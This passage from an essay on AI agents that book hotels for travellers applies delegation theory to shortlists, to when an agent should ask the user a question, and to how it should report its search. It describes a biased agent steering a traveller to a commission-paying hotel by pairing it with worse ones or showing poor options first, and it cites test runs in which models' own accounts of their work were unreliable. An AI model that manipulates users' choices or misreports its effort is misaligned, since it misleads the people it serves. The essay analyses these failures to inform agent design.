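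A shortlist also gives less protection against a biased agent than it appears to. In the delegation model, Kleinberg and Kleinberg proved that any procedure can be replaced, with the same outcome, by one in which the agent makes a single proposal and the principal applies a fixed rule for accepting it. An agent that wants to sell a particular hotel can list it with two worse ones, and the traveller will pick it. But the proof assumes that travellers already know what each hotel is worth to them, and a shortlist is most useful when they don't.

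### Should the agent ask for a standard first?

If the agent asks the traveller for a standard before searching, it doesn't have to invent a meaning for "quiet", the traveller can check the result against what they asked for, and a hotel that pays commission still has to meet the standard. For a repeat purchase, such as the printer paper an office buys every month, the buyer probably knows the right standard already.

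People often learn what they want by seeing what is available. A traveller new to a city can't know whether a quiet room within five minutes of the station is normal or impossible there. If they ask for too much, no hotel qualifies, and if they ask for too little, the agent may stop at a hotel they would have rejected after seeing two others. What users want can also change during the search. Sun and colleagues note in a review of earlier work that a user who wants speed at first may later want more detail.

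A question is worth asking when

chance that the answer changes the choice × loss from the wrong choice

is greater than the cost of the user's attention. Suppose the agent thinks the traveller is equally likely to prefer the quiet hotel or the close one, and the wrong choice would be 20 worse. Asking then saves 10 on average, which easily justifies an interruption that costs 2. If the agent is already 95% sure, asking saves only 1, and it should go ahead without asking.

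This favours searching briefly before asking the user a question. The agent can filter by price and distance, look at what remains and ask, for example, whether the traveller would walk fifteen minutes for a courtyard room or prefer a street-facing room five minutes away. The answer gives the agent a standard based on real hotels. If the user asked for "anything decent", the agent can usually skip the question, but for the anniversary it may need to ask two or three.

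A biased agent could exploit this approach by showing the traveller three poor hotels before asking what would be good enough. The traveller may then set a low standard. In the delegation model, the principal sets the threshold without the agent's help and knows how good the available options usually are. A traveller who doubts the agent's independence could get that knowledge elsewhere, for example by looking at a few hotels on another site before naming a standard.

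### Saying how the search ended

An agent should also say how many options it examined and why it stopped. Kleinberg and Kleinberg give a theoretical reason for this, which is that the principal needs to know *n*, the number of options examined, to set a good threshold, but doesn't need to know what the agent prefers. They suggest that knowing how much effort the agent put in may matter more than knowing what it gains from the proposal.

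A threshold of 0.95 works well when the agent examines 160 hotels, but if it examines only ten, 60% of the time none of them qualifies. If the agent examines ten hotels and its preferences are unrelated to the traveller's, the best threshold is about 0.73, and the result averages 0.83.

A bare number can mislead, though. "I compared 160 hotels" could mean that the agent read all their reviews or only sorted them by price. The traveller also learns less from a comparison of twelve branches of one chain than from a comparison of twelve unrelated hotels. It would be more useful for the agent to report that it checked the price and distance of all 160, read the reviews of 27 and phoned two.

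A traveller who knows why the agent stopped can decide what to do next. If it stopped because a hotel met the standard, a traveller with time to spare can raise the standard. If it ran out of time, they can allow more, and if the booking site stopped loading pages, they can try another site.

The software should take these facts from its record of the pages opened and calls made, since the runs in *CAVEAT* showed that a model's own assurances are unreliable. Travellers who asked for "anything decent" may not want to read any of this, so one sentence is enough for them, with the rest available if they have a problem with the room.
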